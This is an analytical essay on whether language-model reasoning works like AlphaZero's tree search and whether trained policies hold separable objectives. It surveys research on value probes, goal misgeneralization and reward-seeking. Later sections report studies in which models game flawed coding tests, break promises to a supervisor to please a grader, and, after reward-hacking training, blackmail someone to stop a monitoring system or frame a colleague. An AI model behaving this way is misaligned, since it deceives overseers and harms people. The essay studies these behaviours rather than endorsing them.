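A reasoning model can write down several approaches to a problem, reject some of them and return to an earlier step. *DeepSeek-R1* describes this as "in-context search abilities", which reinforcement learning strengthens. The text resembles a search, but the model might choose its answer in some other way.

Suppose the task is to make 24 from the numbers 4, 7, 8 and 8, using each once. A model might write 8 + 8 = 16, find no way to make 24 from 4, 7 and 16, and go back. It might then try 8 ÷ 8 = 1, which leads to 7 − 1 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24. Each function of AlphaZero's search has a possible counterpart in this text.

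| Function | In AlphaZero | In the written solution |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing | The policy network gives each legal move a probability | The model writes a possible first step, such as 8 + 8 |
| Evaluating | The value network scores new positions, and the rules score finished games | The model writes that 4, 7 and 16 cannot make 24 |
| Backing up | Code averages the evaluations found below each move | The later failure counts against 8 + 8 |
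| Choosing | Code turns visit counts into a move | The model continues with 8 ÷ 8 |

AlphaZero's code follows fixed rules to pass evaluations back up the search tree and choose moves. A language model has no such code, so whether a failure changes its next step depends on what the network learned in training.

### DeepSeek's attempt at tree search

Early in R1's development, DeepSeek tried to reproduce AlphaZero's loop. It prompted the model to mark each reasoning step with tags, then searched over these steps using MCTS guided by a pretrained value model. DeepSeek then trained both the language model and the value model on the answers the search found, and repeated the process.

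DeepSeek attributes the failure to two problems. A Go position offers at most 362 moves, but a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, often thousands of times in a row. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each step, but the search then sometimes got stuck on solutions that were better only than close variants. The second problem was the value model, which guided every step of the search. DeepSeek found it hard to train one that judged partial solutions finely enough for the loop to keep improving.

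Process reward models, which score individual steps, had related problems. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning or to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and people cannot label enough steps by hand. The models also led to reward hacking, and retraining them took more computation. DeepSeek found them useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search, but their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning did not justify the extra computation.

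DeepSeek reports no scores for these attempts and says that they do not rule the methods out. It also says that MCTS can improve answers when a value model has already been trained. But DeepSeek could not reproduce the cycle AlphaZero depends on, in which the search and the value model improve each other.

*DeepSearch* (2025), a smaller project, had more success with search during training. It added MCTS to the reinforcement learning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model averaged 62.95% on six mathematics benchmarks after 50 additional training steps, compared with 61.78% after 325 additional steps of ordinary training.

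### Tree search with a trained value function

In an earlier study, *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (2023), Feng, Wan and colleagues tested the parts of such a search separately. They built trees in which each branch adds a sentence or a token to an unfinished text. They sampled solutions from a fine-tuned language model, checked the outcomes, and trained a second network to predict the outcome from each partial solution.

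The choice of evaluator mattered a great deal. On the game of making 24, the same search with the same policy solved 9.2% of problems when a prompted LLaMA model judged the partial solutions, 21.0% when GPT-3.5, a much stronger model, judged them, and 64.8% when the trained value function did. These models are old, but the comparison suggests that a model that can propose good steps may not be able to judge them well in words.

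Tree search uses more computation than writing one solution, so Feng and colleagues compared it with sampling several complete solutions and using a trained scorer to choose among them.

| Task | One solution | Several solutions and a scorer | AlphaZero-style search |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 41.4% | 52.3% | 51.9% |
| Making 24 | 12.7% | 50.6% | 63.3% |
| Winning chess endgames | 58.1% | 73.8% | 96.9% |

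The last two columns used roughly similar numbers of tokens, except that the search needed fewer for making 24. The tree helped a lot on chess endgames, where it could be 50 steps deep, but brought no benefit over sampling on school maths. Backing up values explains much of this difference. A simpler search that used the same value function but always took the best-looking next step won 67.8% of the endgames, and did as well as the full search on school maths, scoring 52.5%.

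One round of training on the successful solutions found by search raised the policy's accuracy on school maths, without search, from 41.4% to 47.9%. Training on solutions from ordinary sampling and filtering, much as in STaR, raised it to 47.5%. Search therefore produced only slightly better training data, although one round is too few to show the effect of repeating the process.

### Counting the same idea twice

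MCTS spends less effort on a branch as its visits accumulate. This makes sense in Go, where different branches begin with different moves, but two branches of text can express the same step in different words, which splits that step's visit count between them. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues call this "count fragmentation" in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026).

In one of their search trees, branch A had 8 visits, while branches B and C had one each. B made the same substitution as A in different words, and C used a different method. Ordinary MCTS gave B and C equal exploration bonuses, about 2.8 times as large as A's, because they had the same number of visits. Trying C would have provided more information than trying B.

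Zhang and colleagues analyze regret, the reward lost by not always choosing the best action, in a simplified setting. They prove that if every inferior strategy has m equivalent wordings, counting each wording separately leads to about m times as much regret in the long run as sharing counts across wordings. With five wordings of each bad idea, for example, the search has to reject each idea about five times.

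Their remedy estimates how familiar a step is from the language model's internal representation of it. Each time a representation occurs, training pairs it with a new random list of +1s and −1s, which a small added network learns to predict. The network's best prediction is the average of the lists paired with that representation so far. The average of n random signs has an expected square of 1/n, so the squared predictions average about 0.25 for a representation seen 4 times and about 0.01 for one seen 100 times. Similar representations produce similar predictions, so different wordings of a step can share a count.

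They tested two small models on five mathematics competitions. The baseline, DAPO, is a reinforcement learning method related to GRPO that uses no tree.

| Method in training | Method when answering | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | Direct sampling | 21.6% | 52.0% |
| DAPO | MCTS | 27.5% | 59.7% |
| MCTS | Direct sampling | 22.3% | 53.3% |
| MCTS | MCTS | 27.8% | 62.1% |
| MCTS with learned counts | Direct sampling | 24.3% | 54.0% |
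| MCTS with learned counts | MCTS | 29.0% | 63.8% |
| MCTS with learned counts | MCTS with learned counts | 32.8% | 66.5% |

Using ordinary MCTS during training improved the models' scores without a tree by only about 1 point. Using it while answering added between 4 and 10 points to the score of every model trained with reinforcement learning. These models therefore had not learned to do everything the external search did within a single written solution.

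Some of that gain may come from voting. While answering, the search rewards a finished solution if its answer matches the majority of those found so far, whereas direct sampling does not use a vote. The comparison between ordinary and learned counts does not have this problem because both searches use the vote.

Shared counts are a less certain explanation for the improvement. The added network stops learning before the test, so its output during the test measures how familiar a step was in training, not how often the current search has tried it. The sharing is also weak. After 16 updates on one branch, the estimated counts of branches with the same approach rose by only 5.5%, while those of branches with different approaches fell by 3.2%. Favouring unfamiliar steps clearly helped, but perhaps partly for reasons other than shared counts.

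A blunter way to avoid repetition is to merge similar branches. In *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026) compared a program that does this with one that uses MCTS, both running small Llama models. On MATH-500, with a limit of 3,000 tokens per problem, the MCTS program ran out of tokens before finishing any solution on up to 74% of problems. The merging program finished solutions sooner, but it permanently discarded branches and used about 2,000 tokens per problem even when allowed 10,000. On school maths with the smaller model, the merging program almost always stopped because it had no branches left to explore.

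A reasoning model needs no tree width or merging threshold set in advance. It can write more on hard problems and less on easy ones, as DeepSeek observed with R1. This flexibility is an advantage over a fixed search, provided that the model stops at the right time.

### Training on written searches

Language models can also learn from written records of searches, including the dead ends. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Stream of Search (SoS)* with Countdown, a game like the Game of 24 but with a target that varies. The records came from hand-written solvers. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits*, there were 500,000 records, and only 57% reached a correct solution.

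A transformer trained from scratch on these records achieved 25% higher search accuracy than one trained only on the best solution paths. The second model's training data had no examples of recovering from a bad step, so one mistake was likely to lead to more. Gandhi and colleagues also report that the first model improved its searches with further training.

The record of a complete search soon becomes too long for a model to read or write. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) explains that Stream of Search therefore relies on heuristic solvers, which produce shorter records but solve fewer problems. AlphaZero avoids this limit because its code stores the search tree outside the network.

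Several other methods use the same idea. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes Searchformer, which trains a transformer on the steps of a planning program, and ASTRO, which rewrites MCTS runs as reasoning with reflection and recovery. Another method adds an explicit backtracking action. The Meta Chain-of-Thought proposal combines training on written searches with reinforcement learning, so that a model learns both the solution and the exploration behind it.

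*Search, Fail, Recover* also cites evidence that when teaching a model to check its work and backtrack, the structure of these records can matter more than correct final answers. This makes such training practical, but it also means a model can learn the form of a search from examples with wrong conclusions.

### MuZero's searches as lessons for a language model

*Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to passing AlphaZero's method on to a language model. The researchers trained MuZero-style programs on four board games: Connect4, Domineering, and simplified forms of Othello and chess-like tic-tac-toe. Each program ran 50 simulations per move, and another program turned the results into short explanations.

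An explanation describes what the chosen move does to the board. It may also describe one alternative and one reply by the opponent, and it ends with the chosen move. The code checks every described move by replaying it under the rules of the game. The visit counts and value estimates help decide what the explanation includes. For example, an explanation normally compares the chosen move with an alternative only if the search values the chosen move at least 0.05 higher. The explanation never includes these numbers or the rest of the tree.

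The language model therefore receives some of the search's conclusions and a little of the evidence for them, but none of the statistics that AlphaZero's network trains on. The text doesn't show whether the search ranked a move slightly or far above the alternatives.

Molfetta and colleagues trained on these explanations in two ways. In fine-tuning, the simpler method, the model learns to write both the explanation and the move. In on-policy self-distillation, only a teacher copy of the model reads the explanation, while the copy being trained writes its own answers without it.

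They then measured the share of games won in 15 new board games and average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. As a control, they also used self-distillation with moves and explanations from a simple rule-based player that does no search.

| Model | Measure | Before | After the control | After search records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | New games won | 15% | 35% | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Mathematics | 24.1% | 33.9% | 36.6% |
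| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | New games won | 53.7% | 55.8% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | Mathematics | 74.9% | 74.9% | 75.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | New games won | 45% | 50% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 19.5% | 19.3% | 19.2% |

The skill transferred to new games in all three cases, but the search accounts for only part of the improvement. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the control produced two thirds of the gain in games and almost four fifths of the gain in mathematics. Much of what this model learned may have been how to follow rules and answer in the required format, since its share of legal moves rose from 65% to 75%. For Llama, the search records brought no benefit beyond the control.

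The clearest benefit specific to search was in new games, where Qwen3-8B's win rate was 7 percentage points higher than after the control, with no matching gain in mathematics. Ordinary fine-tuning on the explanations made this model worse. It had always made legal moves before, but afterwards it did so only 31% of the time and won 16% of its games.

Molfetta and colleagues also compared the Qwen3-4B model's moves with those that a new MuZero search preferred, and found that wins were more common where the two agreed. Agreement shows that the model had learned some of the search's preferences, but a network that never looked ahead could also agree with the search.

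### Lines that models write but do not use

Researchers can also measure the search trees in ordinary reasoning text. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models play a form of four-in-a-row on a 4 × 9 board. Another language model read 9,696 reasoning traces from 14 models and listed every line of play those models considered.

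Models that considered more moves won more often. One model also built larger trees and won more at a higher effort setting, with no change to its weights. But the lines of play were short, with an average maximum depth of 1.8 moves (counting each player's turn as one), compared with an estimated 4 to 6 for people. After Chen and colleagues controlled for how many first moves a model considered, depth did not help predict its success.

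They then tested whether the models backed up what they found, using later positions to judge the first move. Suppose move A makes three in a row but lets the opponent win two turns later, while move B looks weaker but is safe. If the written reasoning includes the opponent's win, a player who backs it up will choose B, while one who judges only the board immediately after each move will choose A.

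Chen and colleagues fitted two formulas, one for a player that backs up scores from deeper positions and one for a player that ignores those positions. Both formulas scored patterns on the board in the same way. The formula that ignored deeper positions predicted every language model's choices better. It alone was right on 1,236 turns, and the other alone was right on 512. In earlier work on people, the result was the reverse.

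An intervention on three models supported this. Deleting the final decision and everything the text said about the chosen move changed the choice in 32% to 60% of cases. Restoring only the paragraphs about the move lowered that rate to between 2.5% and 4.5%, and also restoring the deeper lines of play lowered it by at most another 2.1 percentage points. The written reasoning therefore affects the choice, but mainly through its judgments of the first move.

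These results have two weaknesses. First, a paragraph about the first move may already contain a conclusion that the model reached by looking further ahead, so deleting the deeper lines would change little. Second, the fitted formulas score later positions by simple patterns, which may not match how the models judge them. The study also covers only one game, and newer models may use their longer lines better. Chen and colleagues add that ignoring deep lines can be sensible if a model often makes mistakes about the boards they lead to.

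Backing up may be easier in mathematics, where one contradiction is enough to reject an approach. The model doesn't have to average many uncertain evaluations or allow for an opponent's best reply. But models still make mistakes when backing up. *LongReasonArena* (2025) examined the errors of QwQ, an early reasoning model, on long tasks. In 89.2% of the wrong solutions, the model failed to explore enough alternatives or kept checking the same part without changing anything.

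### Search spaces that grow

A longer search is useful only if it yields information about where the best solution lies. *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces* (Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar, 2026) studies tasks such as planning delivery routes, which have many valid answers of different quality. One program checks whether each step is allowed and another scores the finished plan. Adding customers makes the task harder without requiring new human labels.

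Astorga and colleagues prove a limit that applies to any reasoner, whether it uses a tree or a chain of thought. If the best plan could be any of about N possibilities, the chance of naming it is at most

(I + 1) / log₂ N,

where I is the information that the reasoner has gained about the best plan, in bits. With about a million possibilities, log₂ N is 20, so a reasoner with 9 bits of information succeeds at most half the time. With about a trillion, the same 9 bits allow at most 25%, and reaching 50% requires at least 19 bits. Longer text therefore does not help unless the additional tokens narrow down the possibilities.

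They also define an effective branching factor, which measures how widely a search spreads its effort. For a search with a budget of 64 attempts, the factor is about 93 if it finds a good plan half the time and about 28 if it succeeds 90% of the time. Calculating the factor requires only a budget and a success rate, so researchers could use it to compare a tree search with a reasoning model that writes one long text.

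The searches by Astorga and colleagues discard forbidden steps and merge replies that describe the same action in different words. Merging is safer here than in free text because a program translates each reply into a specific action, such as visiting a particular customer next. They then train the language model on the best plans found or, where an exact solver is available, use it to score possible next steps. They report that this training improves step-by-step reasoning on such tasks. Throughout, separate programs do the checking and scoring, rather than the model judging its own work.

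### Evaluation without a separate evaluator

Written reasoning proposes alternatives and evaluates them, and at least some of those evaluations affect the answer. There is only weak evidence that it uses the results of longer lines to update its evaluations of earlier steps, and evidence from four-in-a-row suggests that it does not. It also has no fixed rule for choosing among alternatives, because the network predicts the next words from everything written so far.

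Written reasoning differs most from tree search in the evaluator. When Feng and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5's judgments with a trained value function and kept the policy the same, the success rate on the Game of 24 tripled. A reasoning model has no separate evaluator to replace, because the same network both proposes steps and judges them. A reader who sees "this cannot reach 24" cannot tell from that sentence how the network reached its judgment or whether it would apply the same standard elsewhere.

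*When LLM Meets Tree Search* distinguishes two uses of reward. In a search, the reward guides the search on one problem and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a user can supply a different reward for the next problem. In reinforcement learning, the reward changes the weights and is not needed after training. A deployed reasoning model keeps the effects of its training reward, but has no reward to guide its work on a new problem unless someone adds an external checker.

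Lacking an evaluator doesn't necessarily make a model's choices worse. *Language Models as Implicit Tree Search* presents a way to train a language model, without an explicit value or reward model, so that its choices approach those of an AlphaZero-like search in the limit. Such a model could make the same decisions as the search while giving people less to inspect.

Some of the evaluation may not appear in the text either. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studied a model that reasons in its internal activations instead of in words. The researchers decoded the model's leading answer at every step of a multiple-choice test. In 32% of cases, the model settled on one answer and then moved away from it, usually towards the correct one. A model that reasons in words might also compare options internally and write down only part of the comparison.

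A better test of backing up would add information instead of deleting it. Researchers could find positions where a model prefers a losing move and has overlooked the refutation. They would then insert a correct line that shows the refutation several moves later but doesn't judge the first move, and let the model choose again. A model that backs up results should abandon the move whether the refutation comes two moves later or six. If it abandons the move only when the line is short, its written search is as shallow as Chen and colleagues found.

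Researchers could test the evaluator by keeping the written lines of play and changing the goal, for instance by announcing that four in a row now loses. The lines would still be accurate, but the ranking of the moves should reverse, as it does when a programmer negates AlphaZero's values. If a model reliably reversed its choices, at every depth and in unfamiliar games, that would show the prompt can replace its standard of evaluation, even though that standard has no separate place in the program.

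## Whether trained policies hold an objective that can be separated from their choices

A programmer can reverse AlphaZero's preferences by negating its values because the values are a separate part of the program. If a trained policy has a mesa-objective, something inside the network should play a similar role. It should have three properties:

- It drives choice. The network evaluates its options, and what it chooses depends on that evaluation.
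- It stays in force off-distribution. In unfamiliar situations the network still chooses what the evaluation favours, even where the evaluation no longer matches the reward.
- It redirects behavior when edited. If researchers raise the evaluation of another option, the network chooses that option and pursues it competently.

The complete AlphaZero program has all three properties. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains that replacing the program's value output with a random function would make its play almost random, while giving every move the same prior would only weaken it somewhat. When KataGo loses to the cyclic attack, its search still chooses moves with high estimated values, so the evaluation guides its play even where it is wrong. It is less clear whether a policy network running alone has any of these properties.

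In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) count an early representation of a later word as a plan only if suppressing it changes the next word, changes some of the words in between and removes the later word from the text. If the text turns into nonsense, they leave the case undecided, because damaging a network is easier than redirecting it. By this test, the small model Gemma-2-2B rhymed a couplet without planning the rhyme, although earlier research had shown that Claude 3.5 Haiku does plan such rhymes. Even a plan that passes the test is not an objective, because a model can aim for the word "rabbit" without having a general standard that ranks "rabbit" above "habit".

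### Values that a model represents but does not use

*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models' internal evaluations drive their choices. It used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B in two environments. In the first, the model has 24 steps to cross a 5 × 5 grid with hidden obstacles and reach the goal. It sees only the four neighbouring cells, but the prompt lists everything it has found so far. The second is WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the model has 15 steps to buy a product and gets a reward between 0 and 1 for how well the product matches the instructions.

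The smaller Qwen model reached the goal on only 12.6% of the grid maps, and the other two models reached it on 55% and 58%. All three often moved back and forth between the same cells.

Luo and colleagues defined the value of each action so they could test whether the models had evaluated their options correctly. In the grid, a move has a higher value if it leaves fewer steps on the shortest path, treating unseen cells as free. In the shop, the value of clicking on a product is the average reward when the model continues 40 times from that click. They trained linear probes to read these values from the model's activations before it had written anything. The grid probe ranks the four moves, and the shop probe predicts which of two products is better.

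| Environment and model | Both right | Only the readout right | Only the policy right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Shop, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| Shop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| Shop, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% | 10.3% |

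In the grid, the readout picked the best move in about 98% of states or more, while the models picked it in 41% to 64%. Luo and colleagues call this mismatch value-policy dissociation. The readout also did well where an obstacle made the straight-line direction to the goal misleading, so it was doing more than locating the goal.

Researchers then tried to make the models act on the values that the probe read from their activations. They pushed the activations along the probe's direction so that a better move would appear to have a higher value, but this had little effect on the models' choices. A larger push worked at some layers, but not consistently.

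Their other method, Natural Value Transport, learns how activations change when values change. For the grid, they paired prompts that differed only in whether one cell was blocked or free. For each pair, they recorded the change in the decoded values, Δv, and the change in the activations, Δh, and then found the matrix B that minimizes

Σ w‖Δh − BΔv‖² + λ‖B‖²,

where w weights the pairs and λ penalizes large entries in B. To favour a move, they multiply B by the desired change in values and add the result to the activations. This shifted the models' preferences more reliably, especially in later layers. Random edits of the same size did not reproduce the pattern, and neither did scrambled versions of B.

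The two methods can have different effects. Suppose two activations both rise with a move's value, but the probe reads only the first and later layers use only the second. Shifting the activations along the probe's direction then changes the probe's output but not the policy's choice. The learned transformation changes both activations, because both changed in the examples it was fitted to, so it can also change the choice.

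Luo and colleagues also combined the two tools during play, using the readout to identify the better action and the transformation to push the model towards it. Success in the grid rose from 14% to 30% for the smaller Qwen model, from 58% to 64% for GPT-OSS and from 59% to 68% for the larger Qwen model. Rewards in the shop rose by 0.03 to 0.09.

These results count against a simple mesa-objective, in which the model stores a value for each option and chooses the option with the highest value. If the model worked this way, an accurate readout of those values would rarely disagree with its choice, and raising an option's value would make the model choose it. The learned transformation does redirect choices, but it may not do so by editing an evaluation. In the grid, it comes from prompts in which a cell became blocked, so adding it might work by making the network represent an obstacle in its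 way. That would change the model's beliefs about the map but not its preferences.

The study has two larger limits. First, none of the three models learned by distilling a search, so the results provide little direct evidence about AlphaZero's policy network. Second, the researchers defined the values, and a model might encode shortest paths but choose by some other standard, such as avoiding cells that earlier text described as risky. The results rule out one candidate for the objective but don't show that the models have no objective.

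### Values inferred from a model's own choices

Another method is to infer the values from the model's actions. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, did this for GPT-OSS-20B in a 9 × 9 grid with a key and a locked door. They fitted a value to every state so that the moves the model tended to choose were those into higher-valued states. They then measured how much less expected value each action had than the best action, given where the model's activations placed it on the grid.

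This loss fell from 0.467 when the researchers forced the model to act at once to 0.268 after it had reasoned in writing. The model's position was harder to read from its activations after reasoning, so better knowledge of the position does not explain the improvement. But the inferred values are a weak description of whatever guides the model, since they predicted only 45% of new actions after reasoning and 29% before, with four actions to choose from.

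When Okcu and colleagues transplanted reasoning from one decision into another, the model's action followed the transplanted text. Their edits to the model's activations had limited effect on the action. The model's preferred action usually settled about halfway through the reasoning, typically hundreds of tokens before the decision appeared in the text.

AlphaZero's network, which is distilled from search, allows a closer comparison because it has a trained value output as well as a policy. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues, 2023) compared the network's policy with one that looks one move ahead and favours the positions the value output rates highest. The two often conflicted in the games tested, which were tic-tac-toe, a larger version of it and Connect Four. The value output was least accurate in positions that training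 had rarely visited, but the program still played well with search, which hid these errors. Having the program sometimes choose moves by value alone during training, and adding mirrored and rotated positions, reduced the conflict by up to 76%.

Leela's network has a similar gap. Jenner and colleagues note that it plays better when outside code tries every move and picks the one with the best value output than when it follows its own policy. But in the forgotten puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues found that the value output agrees with the policy about the puzzle position itself. Leela's policy may therefore lack the correct evaluation when it chooses a move, whereas the language models' activations contained the right ranking on the same input that led to the wrong choice.

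### Game agents that pursued the wrong goal

Earlier experiments tested how game agents behave in situations unlike their training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward comes from reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles and enemies but usually ran past the coin to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

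In another experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time. A third agent earned rewards for opening chests with keys, in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect all of them, although it needed only half.

The CoinRun agent was rewarded for reaching the coin. During training, a "critic" estimated the expected reward, and an "actor", the policy, learned from those estimates. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave high values to positions at the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. They then made the wall permeable. If the actor had learned to seek the positions the critic valued, it would have stayed at the wall. Instead, the agent ran straight through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, so the actor had learned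 to go right.

This is direct evidence that a policy can learn from a value function without acquiring it. It does not show that the policy has an objective, since "go right" could be a reflex. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined the internals of one of these agents, which had learned to reach a piece of cheese that was always near the top right corner of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Predictions based on three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the point where the two routes split, were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The agent seemed to have at least two goals, and the layout of the maze influenced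 which one it pursued.

Mini and colleagues looked at 128 channels about halfway through the network and found 11 that were active at the location of the cheese. They replaced these channels' activations with those from other mazes. The agent's most probable move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. When they set one of the 32,768 activations to a high value, the agent often went to the location of that activation.

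This comes close to redirecting behavior by an edit, since the agent walks competently to a new target. But the control was partial, because the agent sometimes ignored the edited location and was harder to steer to targets far from its usual route to the corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels, so the network must also have tracked it in other ways. The edit also changes the location the network represents for the cheese, not how much the agent prefers cheese to the corner. An edit to the objective would make the agent avoid cheese it had located correctly, or seek something else.

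### Signals of expected success in reasoning models

GRPO trains a reasoning model without a value function, but the model may still learn to estimate its chances of answering correctly. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether its answer would be correct in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026). The probes needed less than 1% of the activations at a layer, which the researchers call value neurons. Other activations, which they call dopamine neurons, track changes in the expected result. They rise when a paragraph makes unexpected progress and fall when it introduces an error.

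Setting the top 1% of value neurons to zero in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning lowered its MATH-500 score from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% over the four layers tested. Setting the same number of random neurons to zero left the score at 74.6%. In the layer where factual recall was also tested, recall scores changed by less than 4 points, while scores on reasoning tests fell by 16 to 40 points.

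Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations. The experiment also shows only that the intervention impairs the model, not that it can steer the model's choices. Setting a value signal to zero might make a model choose badly, but so might removing anything else it needs for reasoning. A stronger test would raise the signal while the model considers one approach, lower it while the model considers another, and check which approach the model continues with.

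A signal of expected success is not necessarily an objective, just as a person can accurately predict that they will fail an exam without caring about the result. Such predictions are still useful for training. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) describes a small estimator that predicts a model's reward from its activations. The prediction serves as the baseline for reinforcement learning, as the group's average reward does in GRPO.

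Correct information can also go unused in a chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers took activations from a chain that ended in a wrong answer, copied them into another run, and recovered the correct answer.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

If a model pursues a goal, changing its beliefs about how to reach the goal should change its behavior. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, used this to test whether models pursue a grader's approval. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the second copy's documents, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership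 prefers finishing the task. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

The models were unfinished versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, taken from a training run without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The grader's supposed preferences also tended to influence coding-style choices more as training went on. A version of gpt-oss-120b trained to reward hack was also more sensitive to the grader than the original, with an average shift of 86 percentage points compared with 33.

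This is better evidence of a separable objective than the probes. The two copies started with the same weights and made opposite choices, but both choices follow from the rule of doing what the grader rewards. Some versions also stated such aims in their reasoning, but the measurement doesn't depend on those statements.

The method still doesn't locate an evaluation inside the network. It edits beliefs by further training, which can have side effects. On the early version of o3, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking below its original rate, probably because they mention honesty so often. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as varying between kinds of task. Their measure does not distinguish a model that pursues approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect another goal.

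### How reward-hacking training generalizes

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so the model could pass only by cheating. It learned to cheat almost every time. It also became more willing to do harm in unrelated scenarios, for example by blackmailing someone to stop a monitoring system or framing a colleague for a violation.

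Some runs had an extra line in the training prompt that described reward hacking as acceptable. Those models cheated too, but their misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. Since the rewards were the same, the rewards alone cannot have determined how the training generalized.

Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model this view of reward hacking in advance, by training it on about 56,000 documents. When asked, the model agreed that reward hacking was acceptable, even under hostile questioning. After reinforcement learning, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, higher than the 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without the documents. A model's stated beliefs can therefore be a poor guide to what it will learn from later training. The result is also a reason for caution about the o3 experiment, which used similar documents,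 although Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models with known targets.

Other studies found narrower effects. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that cheating learned on one kind of puzzle carried over to ordinary programming tests, at lower rates on the harder ones. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), GPT-4o fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking scored 0% on the main measure of misalignment, though a feature associated with a "toxic persona" was more active in it than in a comparison model. A change in persona can also shift behavior across many situations at once, and it need not involve an objective that ranks outcomes.

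### What each training signal can pin down

Visit counts contain more about a search's values than its chosen move does. Rearranging the formula from Grill and colleagues gives the difference in value between two moves from their priors p, their visit shares y and the penalty weight λ:

q(b) − q(a) = λ × (p(a)/y(a) − p(b)/y(b)).

In the two-move example, the priors were 0.70 and 0.30, the shares after 100 simulations were 0.13 and 0.87, and λ was about 0.12. The formula gives a difference of about 0.6, which matches the actual values of −0.2 and +0.4. Someone who knew the priors and the length of the search could recover from the shares how much better one move was than the other. They could not recover the values themselves, because adding the same amount to both leaves the shares unchanged. AlphaZero's other target, the result of the game, supplies the overall level of the values. However,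 the network has to reproduce only the shares and does not have to represent the values that produced them.

A correct-answer filter like STaR's constrains much less, because it treats all solutions with the right answer alike. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by striking out both sixes. The result, 1/4, is right, so the filter keeps the solution. The same trick works for 19/95 but turns 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3. Varied problems can therefore expose a bad rule only if it gives wrong answers on some of them. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that such rewards encourage models to guess an answer and then check it, since a guess that passes gets the same reward as a derivation and more than giving up. It does not test this with a training experiment.

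*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the general problem formally. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both in every training situation. Training in an ambiguous environment may lead to goal misgeneralization.

When only a few training situations separate the goals, the outcome depends on how training weighs those situations. If one maze in 1,000 separates them, a policy with the wrong goal loses at most 0.1% of the available reward on average, and imperfect training may never correct that. In that one maze, however, its regret (the reward it loses) could be the entire reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training to keep the worst regret low rules out this kind of failure, while training on average reward does not. In grid-world tests, regret-based methods were more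 robust, though they did not always find the ideal policy. These methods can help only if some training situation separates the goals.

### Distilling two searches with different values

A more decisive experiment would start with two searches that have the same code but different value functions. Search A's function would assign high value to gold objects, and search B's to round ones. Every coin in the training mazes would be both gold and round, so the two searches would choose the same moves there. Researchers would distill each search into its own set of networks, then run those networks without search in mazes that contain gold squares and silver discs.

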